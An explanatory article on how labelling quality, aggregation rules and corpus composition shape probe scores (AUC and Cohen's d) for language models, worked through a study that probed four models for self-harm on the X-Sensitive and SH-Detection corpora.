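# How labelling quality and corpus composition affect probe scores for language models

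## How a probe turns a labelled corpus into a score

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or whether a social-media post mentions self-harm. The language model stays frozen. If the classifier predicts well on texts outside its training set, the activations carry some information about the labelled property, and many researchers also treat the score as a measure of how well the model represents that property. *Holmes*, a benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, uses probe performance to approximate a model's grasp of a linguistic phenomenon. Its review of 274 earlier probing studies found that 74% relied on classifiers. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2022) critical review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 on word vectors.

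A probe's score depends on the labelled texts as well as on the model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) probed four models for self-harm on two corpora. Every model scored 0.14 to 0.22 higher on one corpus than on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The details of the probing procedure explain how such a gap can arise.

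### From a text to one vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector, using information from the other tokens it has access to. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation that a probe reads. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the self-harm study, has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. A post of 20 tokens therefore yields 560 vectors, but the classifier takes only one as input.

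Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a separate probe at each one and reporting the best score. This slightly inflates the score when they use the same data to choose the layer and evaluate the probe. The exact choice of layer may not matter much in practice. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed four models for the correctness of medical answers and found that a median of eight layers had confidence intervals overlapping that of the best one.

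That leaves the positions in the text. One option is to keep only the vector of the last token, $h_T$, since in a model that reads from left to right this is the one position with the whole text behind it. The other common option is to average over all $T$ positions:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the same score whether one averages the token vectors and then scores the result, or scores every token and then averages the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe the second way.

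The choice of which token positions a probe reads seems minor as long as a study keeps it constant. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones on a Twitter corpus and a Reddit corpus. Averaging over tokens gave their trained classifiers no advantage over reading the last token, and on the Reddit corpus, where the inputs are longer, it made scores much less stable from layer to layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports gains of 0.006 to 0.015 from averaging on sentiment, none of them significant after correction. Taking the maximum over tokens lowered scores on truthfulness by up to 0.10, but that test reused directions fitted at the last token, which puts the maximum at a disadvantage. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros always read the last token, although what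 tends to come at the end of a post may itself differ between corpora.

### Fitting the probe and holding texts back

Each text $i$ now has one vector $h_i$ and one label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for a positive and $-1$ for a negative. The probe gives it the score $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the standard choice, picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right)$$

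The sum is large when texts get scores on the wrong side of zero. The first term penalizes large weights, and $C$ sets the balance between this penalty and the sum. The self-harm study and Mishra and colleagues both use $C = 1$.

The penalty is needed because the vectors have so many coordinates. With 320 training posts and 1,024 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate the posts perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, unless the vectors are arranged in some degenerate way. A perfect score on the training posts is therefore uninformative. Control tasks exploit this separability by scoring probes on random labels.

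In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the corpus into five equal parts, fits the probe on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. A stratified split keeps the proportion of positives the same in every part. With a balanced corpus of 400 posts, each fit uses 320 posts, and each test part holds 40 positives and 40 negatives. The reported score is the mean of the five test scores.

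Related texts have to stay together in such a split. Mishra and colleagues paired every medical question with a correct and an incorrect answer and kept both versions on the same side, since training on one version would help the probe classify the other in the test set. A larger limit is that all five parts come from one corpus however it is split, so cross-validation guards against a probe that has memorised particular posts but not against one that relies on some regularity found throughout the corpus.

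### AUC counts pairs

The score is usually the area under the ROC curve, or AUC (some papers write AUROC). The curve plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains for radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. On a dataset, the AUC is the average over every pair of one positive and one negative, where a pair counts as 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the positive scores lower. The paper's example uses one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. These form 2,958 pairs with a total of 2,642 points, so the AUC is 0.893.

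Here is a smaller case, with invented scores for six posts.

| Post | Label | Kind | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | self-harm | literal | 2.1 |
| P2 | self-harm | literal | 1.4 |
| P3 | self-harm | figurative | 0.3 |
| N1 | control | mental-health advocacy | 0.9 |
| N2 | control | everyday | −0.5 |
| N3 | control | everyday | −1.2 |

There are nine pairs of a positive and a control. P1 and P2 score higher than all three controls, which makes six correct pairs, and P3 scores higher than N2 and N3 but lower than N1. So the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if P1's score were 210 instead of 2.1. It would also be the same if every control appeared ten times, because AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. Changing the kinds of examples in the corpus can still change the AUC.

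### AUC as a weighted average over kinds

Sort the positives into kinds, so that each positive belongs to exactly one, and do the same with the negatives. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of positives that are of kind $i$, $\nu_j$ the share of negatives of kind $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the AUC one gets from positives of kind $i$ and negatives of kind $j$ alone. Now draw a random positive and, independently, a random negative. The chance that they are of kinds $i$ and $j$ is $\pi_i \nu_j$, and given those kinds the chance of a correct order is $A_{ij}$. Adding up over all the combinations gives

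$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_i\, \nu_j\, A_{ij}$$

Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove this identity for demographic groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, but it also holds for groups of posts. In the six-post example, 2/3 of the positives are literal and 1/3 of the controls are advocacy. Three of the four combinations have an AUC of 1, and the fourth, figurative against advocacy, has an AUC of 0. The fourth has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the overall AUC is 8/9. Suppose another corpus has the same four kinds of post, with the same scores within each kind, but half its positives are figurative and half its controls are advocacy. The weight of figurative against advocacy is now 1/4, and the overall AUC falls to 0.75 even though the model and the probe are unchanged.

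The overall AUC lies between the worst $A_{ij}$ and the best. If the positives are fixed and the negatives are either easy or hard, raising the share of hard negatives by ten percentage points lowers the AUC by a tenth of the difference between the AUCs on easy and hard negatives. The terms where $i$ and $j$ come from different groups can also matter a great deal, as Kallus and Zhou show with a recidivism score on which a higher value means a safer defendant. The AUCs within each group were similar, at 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white defendants who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outranked Black defendants who reoffended violently in 81%. For a probe, the groups are the sources of the text. If all the positives in a corpus come from one forum and all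 the negatives from another, every pair is cross-source, and any constant difference in style that the probe picks up between the forums directly affects its AUC.

The identity is exact for fixed scores. Under cross-validation, it holds within each test fold, where one probe produced all the scores. If one also changes the mix of training texts and refits the probe, $w$ and the $A_{ij}$ change, so reweighting the old $A_{ij}$ gives only a first estimate of the new AUC.

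### The difference of means and Cohen's *d*

Some studies report a second number that needs no fitted classifier. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, subtract, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $u$, and each text's score is its projection $s_i = u \cdot h_i$. Cohen's *d* is then the distance between the two class means of these scores, measured in units of the spread within the classes:

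$$d = \frac{\bar s_+ - \bar s_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Without the division, the raw distances could not be used to compare models. In the self-harm study they range from 3.1 to 6,767, largely because some models have larger activations.

There is a bridge from *d* to AUC. If the scores in both classes follow normal curves with equal variance, the difference between a random positive and a random negative is also normal, with mean $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ and variance $\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, so

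$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(d/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (With *d* defined as above, the variances need not in fact be equal.) Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note, works through the heights of American men and women: means of 69.7 and 64.3 inches and standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6 give a *d* of 2.00, and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, tabulates the way back, $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$.

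| *d* | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

AUC rises more slowly at high values of *d*. Increasing *d* by half a unit adds about 0.10 to AUC in the middle of the table and about 0.02 at the end, so equal gaps in AUC do not mean equal gaps in separation.

The conversion works only when AUC and *d* are computed from the same scores. Probing papers often compute the AUC along the logistic probe's direction $w$ and *d* along the difference of means $u$. A model whose signal is spread over many coordinates can have a high AUC along $w$ and a modest *d* along $u$. A mixed corpus also makes the assumption of normality less plausible, since two kinds of positive with different typical scores produce a skewed or two-peaked distribution.

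*d* also depends on which texts it is computed on, and it comes out too high on the texts that supplied the class means. With $n$ texts per class and $D$ equally noisy dimensions, labels unrelated to those texts would still produce a *d* of about $\sqrt{2D/n}$, which is 0.45 for 20 dimensions and 200 texts per class. Yao and colleagues compute their direction on the training texts and score it on others, but Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe no such split for this step.

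Mishra and colleagues found that the plain difference of means performed as well as their logistic probe. Yao and colleagues found that, with the same two models, trained probes did clearly better on the Twitter corpus but only slightly better on the Reddit one, so the advantage of one probe over another depends on the corpus.

### The dataset is not the task

Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of four things, $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$: the probe $g$, the model $f$, the data $\mathcal{D}_O$ used to train the model, and the labelled data $\mathcal{D}_P$ used to train and test the probe. Conclusions often leave out $\mathcal{D}_P$. For example, "The model represents self-harm with AUC 0.9" mentions only the model and a property, but the experiment measured that score at one layer, with one type of probe, on a few hundred posts with a particular set of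 labels.

It is a mistake to treat a dataset as if it were the task it represents. A task is something like "tell whether the writer is disclosing self-harm". A dataset is a finite set of texts that somebody collected and labelled, and it may represent the task well or badly. Belinkov credits Ravichander and colleagues with pointing out that the match is imperfect. For some properties the mismatch is small. Waldis and colleagues say that the labels in their benchmark are typically unambiguous, which is plausible for parts of speech. But two teams labelling self-harm disclosures can easily disagree about a dark joke, a song lyric or a message from a worried friend, and their corpora then define different tasks under the same name.

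Mishra and colleagues measured how changing the dataset affects a probe's score when the other three arguments are fixed. They trained a probe on one medical exam corpus and applied it, at the same layer and without refitting, to two others. Its AUC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. They rewrote the second corpus's questions in the format of the first and found that the difference in format did not explain the loss. They conclude that the probe's signal is "partly bound to dataset structure". Belinkov argues that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make, but that relative claims can be sound with proper controls. He also said that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition had not been well studied.

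The corpus $\mathcal{D}_P$ affects the score through its labels, its mix of texts, its size and its surface cues. Labels determine whether a text is the positive or the negative in a pair. In training, a wrong label misdirects the fit, and in the test part it lowers the score of a probe that ranked the text correctly. The mix of positive and negative kinds sets the weights $\pi_i$ and $\nu_j$ and, through training, partly determines the $A_{ij}$. Size limits how good a direction the fit can find among a thousand or more coordinates, and it determines how much the score would change with a fresh sample. A test part of 40 positives and 40 negatives contains 1,600 pairs, but these come from only 80 posts. Surface cues, such as a keyword, a typical length or the style of one source, raise the AUC wherever they correlate with the label, whether or not the model represents the concept. These cues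 are present in all five parts of the corpus, so the cross-validated score includes their effect.

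## A study that probed self-harm in two corpora

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied where and how language models represent information about self-harm, partly to inform tools that flag people at risk. They used four models, ranging in size from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to Gemma-3-4B (4 billion). At every layer of each model, they trained a logistic probe on the last token's activation and measured its AUC over five folds. They did this once with 400 posts from X-Sensitive, a corpus of posts on X (formerly Twitter), and once with 600 posts from another corpus, SH-Detection.

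In both corpora, the self-harm signal is located in the last 3 to 7% of layers, which is roughly layer 26 or 27 of Qwen's 28. The strength of the signal differs between the two corpora.

| | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 400 | 600 |
| Lowest AUC among the four models | 0.703 | 0.923 |
| Highest AUC among the four models | 0.817 | 0.972 |
| Range across models | 0.114 | 0.049 |

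The worst score on SH-Detection is 0.106 higher than the best score on X-Sensitive. The four models score 0.220, 0.144, 0.168 and 0.152 higher on SH-Detection than on X-Sensitive. Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than the difference between the best and worst models on either corpus, so the choice of corpus affected the scores more than the choice of model.

The model that scored lowest on both corpora also had the largest gap between them, with 0.703 on X-Sensitive and 0.923 on SH-Detection. Its probe ranked the control above the positive in 30% of pairs on X-Sensitive and 8% on SH-Detection. The model with the best score on SH-Detection, 0.972, scored 0.804 on X-Sensitive, where another model reached 0.817. The top-scoring model therefore differs between the corpora, although a difference of 0.013 is too small to take seriously on 400 posts.

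### Three mismatches between text and tables

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe the AUC gap in their text as 0.12 to 0.17. Their table gives 0.144 to 0.220, with a mean of 0.171, so the text understates the effect. They also describe the scores as varying less from fold to fold on SH-Detection. That isn't true of Qwen, whose spread went from 0.016 to 0.017. (Fold spreads depend on sample size among other things, so a fall would not have been a clean sign of better labels anyway.)

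The third mismatch is in Cohen's *d*. According to the text, it rises by about 1 from X-Sensitive to SH-Detection, but for Gemma it rose by only 0.47.

Gemma's rise in *d* is also odd because it is much smaller than the AUC gaps imply. The normal-curve conversion would turn the four gaps into rises in *d* of very roughly 0.9 to 1.5, and Gemma's is about half the bottom of that range. The most likely reason is that the AUC and *d* come from different directions in the activations. The size of the corpus effect therefore depends on which measure one uses, and for Gemma the difference is large. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that the most accurate probes do not always go with the most separable classes. They also conclude that Gemma represents self-harm in a slightly different and more intricate way than the other models, but testing that claim would require a design that can separate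 the effect of the corpus from that of the model.

They also compared the difference-of-means directions from different layers. On both corpora and in all four models, directions from early layers resembled each other, as did directions from late layers, but early and late directions were nearly at right angles. In Gemma, the directions changed abruptly at layers 5 to 8, most visibly on SH-Detection. The overall pattern and the location of the signal hold across the two corpora, which differ mainly in how well the probe ranks the posts.

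### The explanation on offer

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the AUC gap to the corpora rather than the models, which seems right because all four models show it. They say X-Sensitive has more figurative language and subtler negatives, while SH-Detection has cleaner, binary labels. They did not test any of this, for example by counting figurative posts, relabelling a sample or swapping one corpus's controls for the other's.

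The gap appears in all four models, but that doesn't help to choose among the explanations either. The models all processed the same 400 posts and the same 600 posts, so whatever makes the first set harder affects all of them. Judging the explanations requires looking at how people made the two corpora.

### How X-Sensitive came about

*Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) introduced X-Sensitive, a corpus built for content moderation. Perez-Almendros worked on both this paper and the probing study, so the probing team had inside knowledge of the corpus. It contains 8,000 English tweets labelled for six kinds of sensitive content: conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. A tweet can have several labels, and those with any label have 1.4 on average.

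The tweets came from keyword searches. For self-harm, the team took terms from earlier research on eating disorders and suicidal ideation and added characteristic phrases from Reddit posts. They checked the candidates by hand and removed words that usually mean something else, such as "snow", which can mean cocaine. This left 56 seed terms for self-harm.

They then expanded the list with word embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when words occur in similar contexts. They grouped the seed vectors into clusters, kept the relevant ones, and found the words nearest to the centre of each, then the nearest neighbours of those words. After another check by hand, the self-harm list had 734 keywords, and the lists for the other categories had 2,608 in total.

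Keyword retrieval selected the negatives as well as the positives. Tweets that matched a keyword but were harmless stayed in the corpus as "not sensitive", and they make up 51.2% of it. Antypas and colleagues list the terms most specific to each class, which are "suicide", "suicidal", "attempt", "commit" and "ideation" for self-harm, and "physically", "depressing", "triggering", "mental" and "depression" for the non-sensitive class. Many of the harmless tweets are therefore about mental health or use its vocabulary, which fits the claim that X-Sensitive has subtle negatives. However, the two lists share no words, and a probe that had learned little more than the word "suicide" might still score fairly well. Length is a weaker cue, since self-harm tweets average 166 characters and non-sensitive ones 176.

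The dataset's Hugging Face card, *X-Sensitive* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024), includes a sample row with a keyword field. The tweet is a cheerful remark about aliens that contains a swear word, the keyword is a variant of that word, and the label is profanity. Researchers can use such a field to check which search terms occur both in tweets labelled as self-harm and in tweets without that label, and which occur in only one group.

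### Who labelled the tweets, and by what rule

At least three coders read each tweet and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" for every category. The 523 coders came from the crowdwork platform Prolific and were selected for fluency in English. They saw 15 worked examples before starting. The team planted test questions and excluded people who failed them, rushed or always gave the same answer.

The coding guidelines define self-harm content as posts "depicting, promoting, or glorifying violence or harm against oneself", with eating disorders and suicide as examples. Antypas and colleagues derived their categories from the community guidelines of social media platforms, and told coders that sensitive content is content that violates such guidelines. The label is therefore closer to a judgement about whether a moderator should look at a post than about whether its writer is in danger. Someone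 who writes that they have been thinking about suicide is not obviously depicting, promoting or glorifying anything, and coders could reasonably disagree about such a post. The self-harm definition also lacks the exclusion that the guidelines make for posts that merely talk about drugs, so each coder had to decide how to label a news item or a song lyric unless one of the 15 examples covered it.

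The team gave a tweet a label if at least one coder said "yes" and none said "no". A tweet that got one "yes" and two "not sure" answers for self-harm was therefore labelled as self-harm. A tweet that got two "yes" answers and one "no" went into the non-sensitive class if no other category applied, and the probing study took its controls from that class.

Agreement among the coders was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.49 over all the classes and 0.56 for the simpler question of whether a tweet was sensitive at all. Antypas and colleagues note that this is in line with similar studies or better. Agreement on the simpler question also varied with age, from 0.52 among coders aged 40 to 65 to 0.59 among those aged 26 to 39, and younger coders tended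 to flag more.

Both figures cover more than self-harm, and profanity probably influences them far more than self-harm does, because it is ten times as common in the corpus and much easier to spot. Agreement on self-harm alone could be higher than 0.49 or much lower. Anyone can calculate it, since the team released every coder's answers with the dataset.

About 240 of the 8,000 tweets (3.0%) have the self-harm label, and a balanced sample of 400 needs 200 of them. The 200 controls can come from about 4,100 non-sensitive tweets. A team repeating the study would therefore get nearly the same positives but could draw an entirely different set of controls, and that alone might change its AUC.

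### Other classifiers on the same tweets

If self-harm is hard to recognise in X-Sensitive, other systems should struggle with it too. Antypas and colleagues tested a range of systems, and most did badly. The researchers measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that get flagged). The table shows F1 out of 100 for their best fine-tuned model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt.

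| Class | Share of tweets | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 30.4% | 90.6 | 82.9 |
| Conflictual | 17.3% | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| Sexually explicit | 9.7% | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| Drugs | 3.9% | 53.9 | 64.9 |
| Spam | 3.4% | 61.2 | 26.2 |
| Self-harm | 3.0% | 50.6 | 53.2 |

Commercial moderation tools did no better on self-harm. OpenAI's moderation service scored 46.3 and Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 43.6, which may be partly because their definitions of self-harm differ from the one in X-Sensitive.

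Much of the reason these F1 scores are low is that self-harm tweets are rare, so the scores don't independently confirm that the tweets are difficult. The test set has 2,000 tweets, of which about 60 are self-harm. Suppose a classifier catches 48 of the 60 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 1,940, which is about 78 tweets. More than half of the tweets it flags are wrong, and its F1 is 52. On a balanced set, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, its F1 would be 87. Its AUC, counting ties as half, would be 0.88 in both cases. An F1 in the low fifties is therefore compatible with a higher AUC than any of the four probes reached on X-Sensitive.

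Rarity does not fully explain the differences in score. Conflictual language is nearly twice as common as sexually explicit material, yet the fine-tuned model scores 24 points lower on it. But the same model does only slightly worse on self-harm than on drugs, a class of similar size. The scores are also uncertain. When GPT-4o was given examples in its prompt, its F1 on self-harm fell from 53.2 to 41.9, and with only about 60 positives it is hard to tell how much of that drop is noise. These results support only the conclusion that the self-harm tweets are not easy to classify.

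The self-harm scores also come from models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) reports newer results on the broader question of whether a tweet is sensitive at all. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3's 85.6, though on a somewhat different portion of the data. Two years of progress in language models have not made the labels much easier to reproduce. The tweets may be hard to classify, or the labels may be partly arbitrary, so that no model can learn to predict them better.

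Zhang and colleagues suspect that a single "sensitive" label mixes several criteria, such as whether the wording is offensive on the surface, whether the author means harm, and whether the post contains usable instructions. To separate these, they had GPT-4.1 rate each post on six factors and derived a label for each criterion from the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 94% of the X-Sensitive posts that had any sensitive label. When asked to judge by the author's intention alone, it caught only 30% of the posts that counted as unsafe on that criterion. The 30% is uncertain because the separate labels come from a model's ratings, although human annotators largely agreed with such labels on a sample. "Depicting, promoting, or glorifying" also mixes criteria, so a probe trained on it could score well by detecting depictions and missing everything else.

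### What differs between the two samples

SH-Detection is a dataset with a binary self-harm label that Tharsi published on Hugging Face in 2025. Showing that its labels are cleaner than X-Sensitive's would require at least the number of annotators per post, the rule for combining their answers and a measure of their agreement, all for the self-harm label in both corpora. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not make that comparison, and X-Sensitive's published alphas cover only that corpus and a label other than self-harm. The claim that SH-Detection's labels are cleaner therefore has no measured basis. A high AUC can't provide one, because cleaner labels are supposed to explain the AUC.

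Label quality is also only one of several things that changed between the two experiments.

| | X-Sensitive sample | SH-Detection sample |
|---|---|---|
| Source | tweets found with keyword lists for several sensitive topics | a separate dataset devoted to self-harm |
| Positive | a tweet with the self-harm label, possibly among other labels | a post with the dataset's own self-harm label |
| Control | a tweet with none of the six sensitive labels | any post without the self-harm label |
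| Posts | 400 | 600 |
| Posts in each training fit | 320 | 480 |

The difference in each row could change the AUC even if the labels stayed the same. The SH-Detection probes had 50% more training posts. The two corpora define positives differently, so the probes may not have been learning the same concept. A probe could also use patterns that come from how its own corpus was collected, such as the choice of search terms, and that are absent from the other corpus.

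Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros chose controls in a way that counts against their own explanation. On X-Sensitive, they used only tweets with no sensitive label as controls. This excluded angry, obscene and drug-related tweets, which are probably some of the harmless posts most similar to those of a person in distress. It also created a difference unrelated to self-harm, because positives could contain swearing that the coders labelled as profanity, but controls could not. On SH-Detection, a control only had to lack the self-harm label, so rants and complaints could be included. If the two corpora were otherwise alike, one would expect these rules to make X-Sensitive the easier of the two.

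The examples that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros print also suggest that SH-Detection has the subtler negatives. Their control from X-Sensitive begins "Just watched the game", which hardly anyone would mistake for a disclosure of self-harm. Their control from SH-Detection includes the words "done with the stress", which is much closer to what a person in trouble might write. If these examples were typical, the gap in AUC would be even harder to explain. But they may well not be typical. One post from each corpus is very little evidence, and the depression-related vocabulary of X-Sensitive's non-sensitive class is some evidence to the contrary. That vocabulary describes the whole class of about 4,100 tweets, though, and the probes only saw the few hundred controls in the sample. Someone could read those controls in an afternoon and mark the ones that mention distress.

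## Annotation rules and label errors

Each X-Sensitive label combines the answers of at least three coders. Any sensible aggregation rule gives the same label when the coders agree, but when they disagree, the choice of rule determines whether the post is labelled positive or negative, and therefore which order of scores counts as correct.

### From several answers to one label

Antypas and colleagues gave a tweet a label if at least one coder said "yes" and none said "no". Suppose that each of $k$ coders independently says "no" with probability $n$ and "not sure" with probability $u$. The probability that nobody says "no" is $(1-n)^k$. This includes the case where everybody is unsure, which earns no label, so

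$$P(\text{label}) = (1-n)^k - u^k$$

A coder might answer "yes" to a contested post with probability 0.5, "no" with probability 0.4 and "not sure" with probability 0.1. Three coders would then give the post the label with probability 0.6³ − 0.1³ = 0.215. The probability would be 0.5 under a majority vote, where at least two of the three have to say "yes", and 0.875 if a single "yes" were enough. The table repeats the calculation for three other kinds of post, with invented answer probabilities.

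| Post | Yes / no / not sure | X-Sensitive's rule | Majority vote | Any "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear self-harm | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| Contested | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Hard to read | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.513 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
| Clearly harmless | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.143 |

Antypas and colleagues say they avoided a majority rule to make the dataset more realistic and challenging, and to give more weight to the recall of potentially sensitive content. Their rule favours recall when coders are unsure about a post but works against it when they disagree, because one "no" overrides any number of "yes" answers. The rule also gets stricter as coders are added. With five coders instead of three, the contested post gets the label with probability 0.078.

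The released labels may not exactly follow the rule stated in the paper. Anyone who accepts the dataset's access conditions can use the coders' individual answers to check whether tweets with two "yes" answers and one "no" carry the label.

### Errors in the test labels

Assume for now that every post either is or is not about self-harm, regardless of how the coders labelled it. Let $a$ be the share of labelled positives that are truly negative, $b$ the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive, and $A$ the AUC the probe would get with correct labels. Assume also that the errors are independent of the probe's scores within each true class, so that mislabelled posts have the same distribution of scores as correctly labelled posts of the same true class. A random pair of one labelled positive and one labelled negative then falls into one of four types.

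| The labelled positive is truly | The labelled negative is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| positive | positive | $(1-a)\,b$ | ½ |
| negative | negative | $a\,(1-b)$ | ½ |
| negative | positive | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac12 + (1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

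Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this for any scoring function and any $a+b$ below 1. Label errors pull the AUC towards 0.5 by a fixed proportion that depends only on the sum $a+b$. A perfect probe would score $1-(a+b)/2$, the highest AUC the labels allow.

The formula gives the error rate X-Sensitive's labels would need for label errors alone to explain the self-harm result. The larger Llama model in the study scored 0.972 on SH-Detection and 0.804 on X-Sensitive. If it would score 0.972 on X-Sensitive with correct labels, then $1-a-b$ has to be 0.304/0.472 = 0.644, so $a+b$ is about 0.36. That would be the case if, for example, 18% of the labels in each class were wrong. If SH-Detection has errors too, the true AUC there is above 0.972, and X-Sensitive would need slightly more errors.

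The other three models had the same labels, so their results should give the same $a+b$. Two roughly do, at 0.32 each, but Qwen's give 0.52. Errors of this kind should also shrink the differences between models by the same factor as everything else, so the range of 0.049 on SH-Detection should fall to about 0.03 on X-Sensitive, but it is 0.114. Some of that is sampling noise, but errors in the test labels do not seem to be the whole explanation.

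How the errors would have to divide between $a$ and $b$ also matters. If all of them were self-harm tweets hidden among the roughly 4,100 non-sensitive ones, there would have to be nearly 1,500 of these, about six times as many as the tweets with the label. So a large part of the 0.36 would have to come from false positives. That is easier than it sounds when positives are rare. Menon and colleagues give the conversion from the rates at which annotators flip true labels:

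$$a = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\rho_-}{\pi_{\text{obs}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\pi\,\rho_+}{1-\pi_{\text{obs}}}$$

$\pi$ is the true share of positives, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is the share labelled positive, $\rho_+$ is the share of true positives that annotators miss, and $\rho_-$ is the share of true negatives that they wrongly flag. If 3% of posts are positive, and annotators miss 20% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, then the share of labelled positives that are really negative, $a$, is 0.29, and the share of labelled negatives that are really positive, $b$, is 0.006. Drawing a balanced sample afterwards doesn't lower either error rate, because the posts are drawn from within each labelled class.

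A strict aggregation rule has an advantage here. Suppose 3% of the posts in a corpus are clearly about self-harm and the rest are clearly harmless. With the answer probabilities given earlier, $a$ would be 0.03 under X-Sensitive's rule, 0.19 under a majority vote and 0.82 if a single "yes" were enough. Real tweets found by keyword are more ambiguous than these posts, but a third of X-Sensitive's positives would have to be wrong even though no coder objected to any of them.

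Whether a label is wrong also depends on how the concept is defined. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that the positives their probes missed on X-Sensitive included legal and news contexts and references to pop culture. A news item about a suicide arguably depicts self-harm, so the label is defensible under the coding guidelines, but it is an error if the concept is a person in distress. The same labels can therefore give a small $a$ for one concept and a large $a$ for a related one.

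### When errors follow the score

The formula fails when errors are related to the probe's scores, which they often are. People mislabel borderline posts more than clear ones, and a good probe gives borderline posts scores in the middle. The six invented posts from the first section are three positives and three controls, with an AUC of 0.89. If the coders swap the labels of one positive and one control, $a$ and $b$ are both 1/3, and the formula gives 0.63, which is the average over all possible swaps. The observed AUC is 1 if they swap the two borderline posts, which have scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.33 if they swap the clearest positive and the clearest control.

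*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) reports a test of this kind on real data, using scores that rank a surface label well and a label for meaning poorly. On XSTest, a safety test set with 450 items, the AUC for meaning was 0.592. Changing 36 labels (8%) to agree with the score raised the AUC to 0.835. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered it to 0.526. On a larger set, changing 162 of 1,319 labels raised the AUC from 0.517 to 0.716. In the study, these count as large numbers of changes, because its aim was to check whether a few unlucky labels could have produced its findings. But an annotation team with a consistent bias could easily mislabel 8% of posts in the same direction.

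Labels that come from a keyword or a source forum are an extreme case. Suppose someone labels every post from a support forum as self-harm and an equal number of posts from a general forum as controls, but a fifth of the support-forum posts are from worried friends and moderators. A probe that detects only the support forum's style, and gives all its posts the same high score, has an observed AUC of 1. Measured against correct labels, its AUC would be 0.92, since one true negative in six comes from the support forum and ties with the positives. By the formula, the label errors should have lowered the score to 0.83, but they raised it to 1 because the labels and the probe both separate posts by forum.

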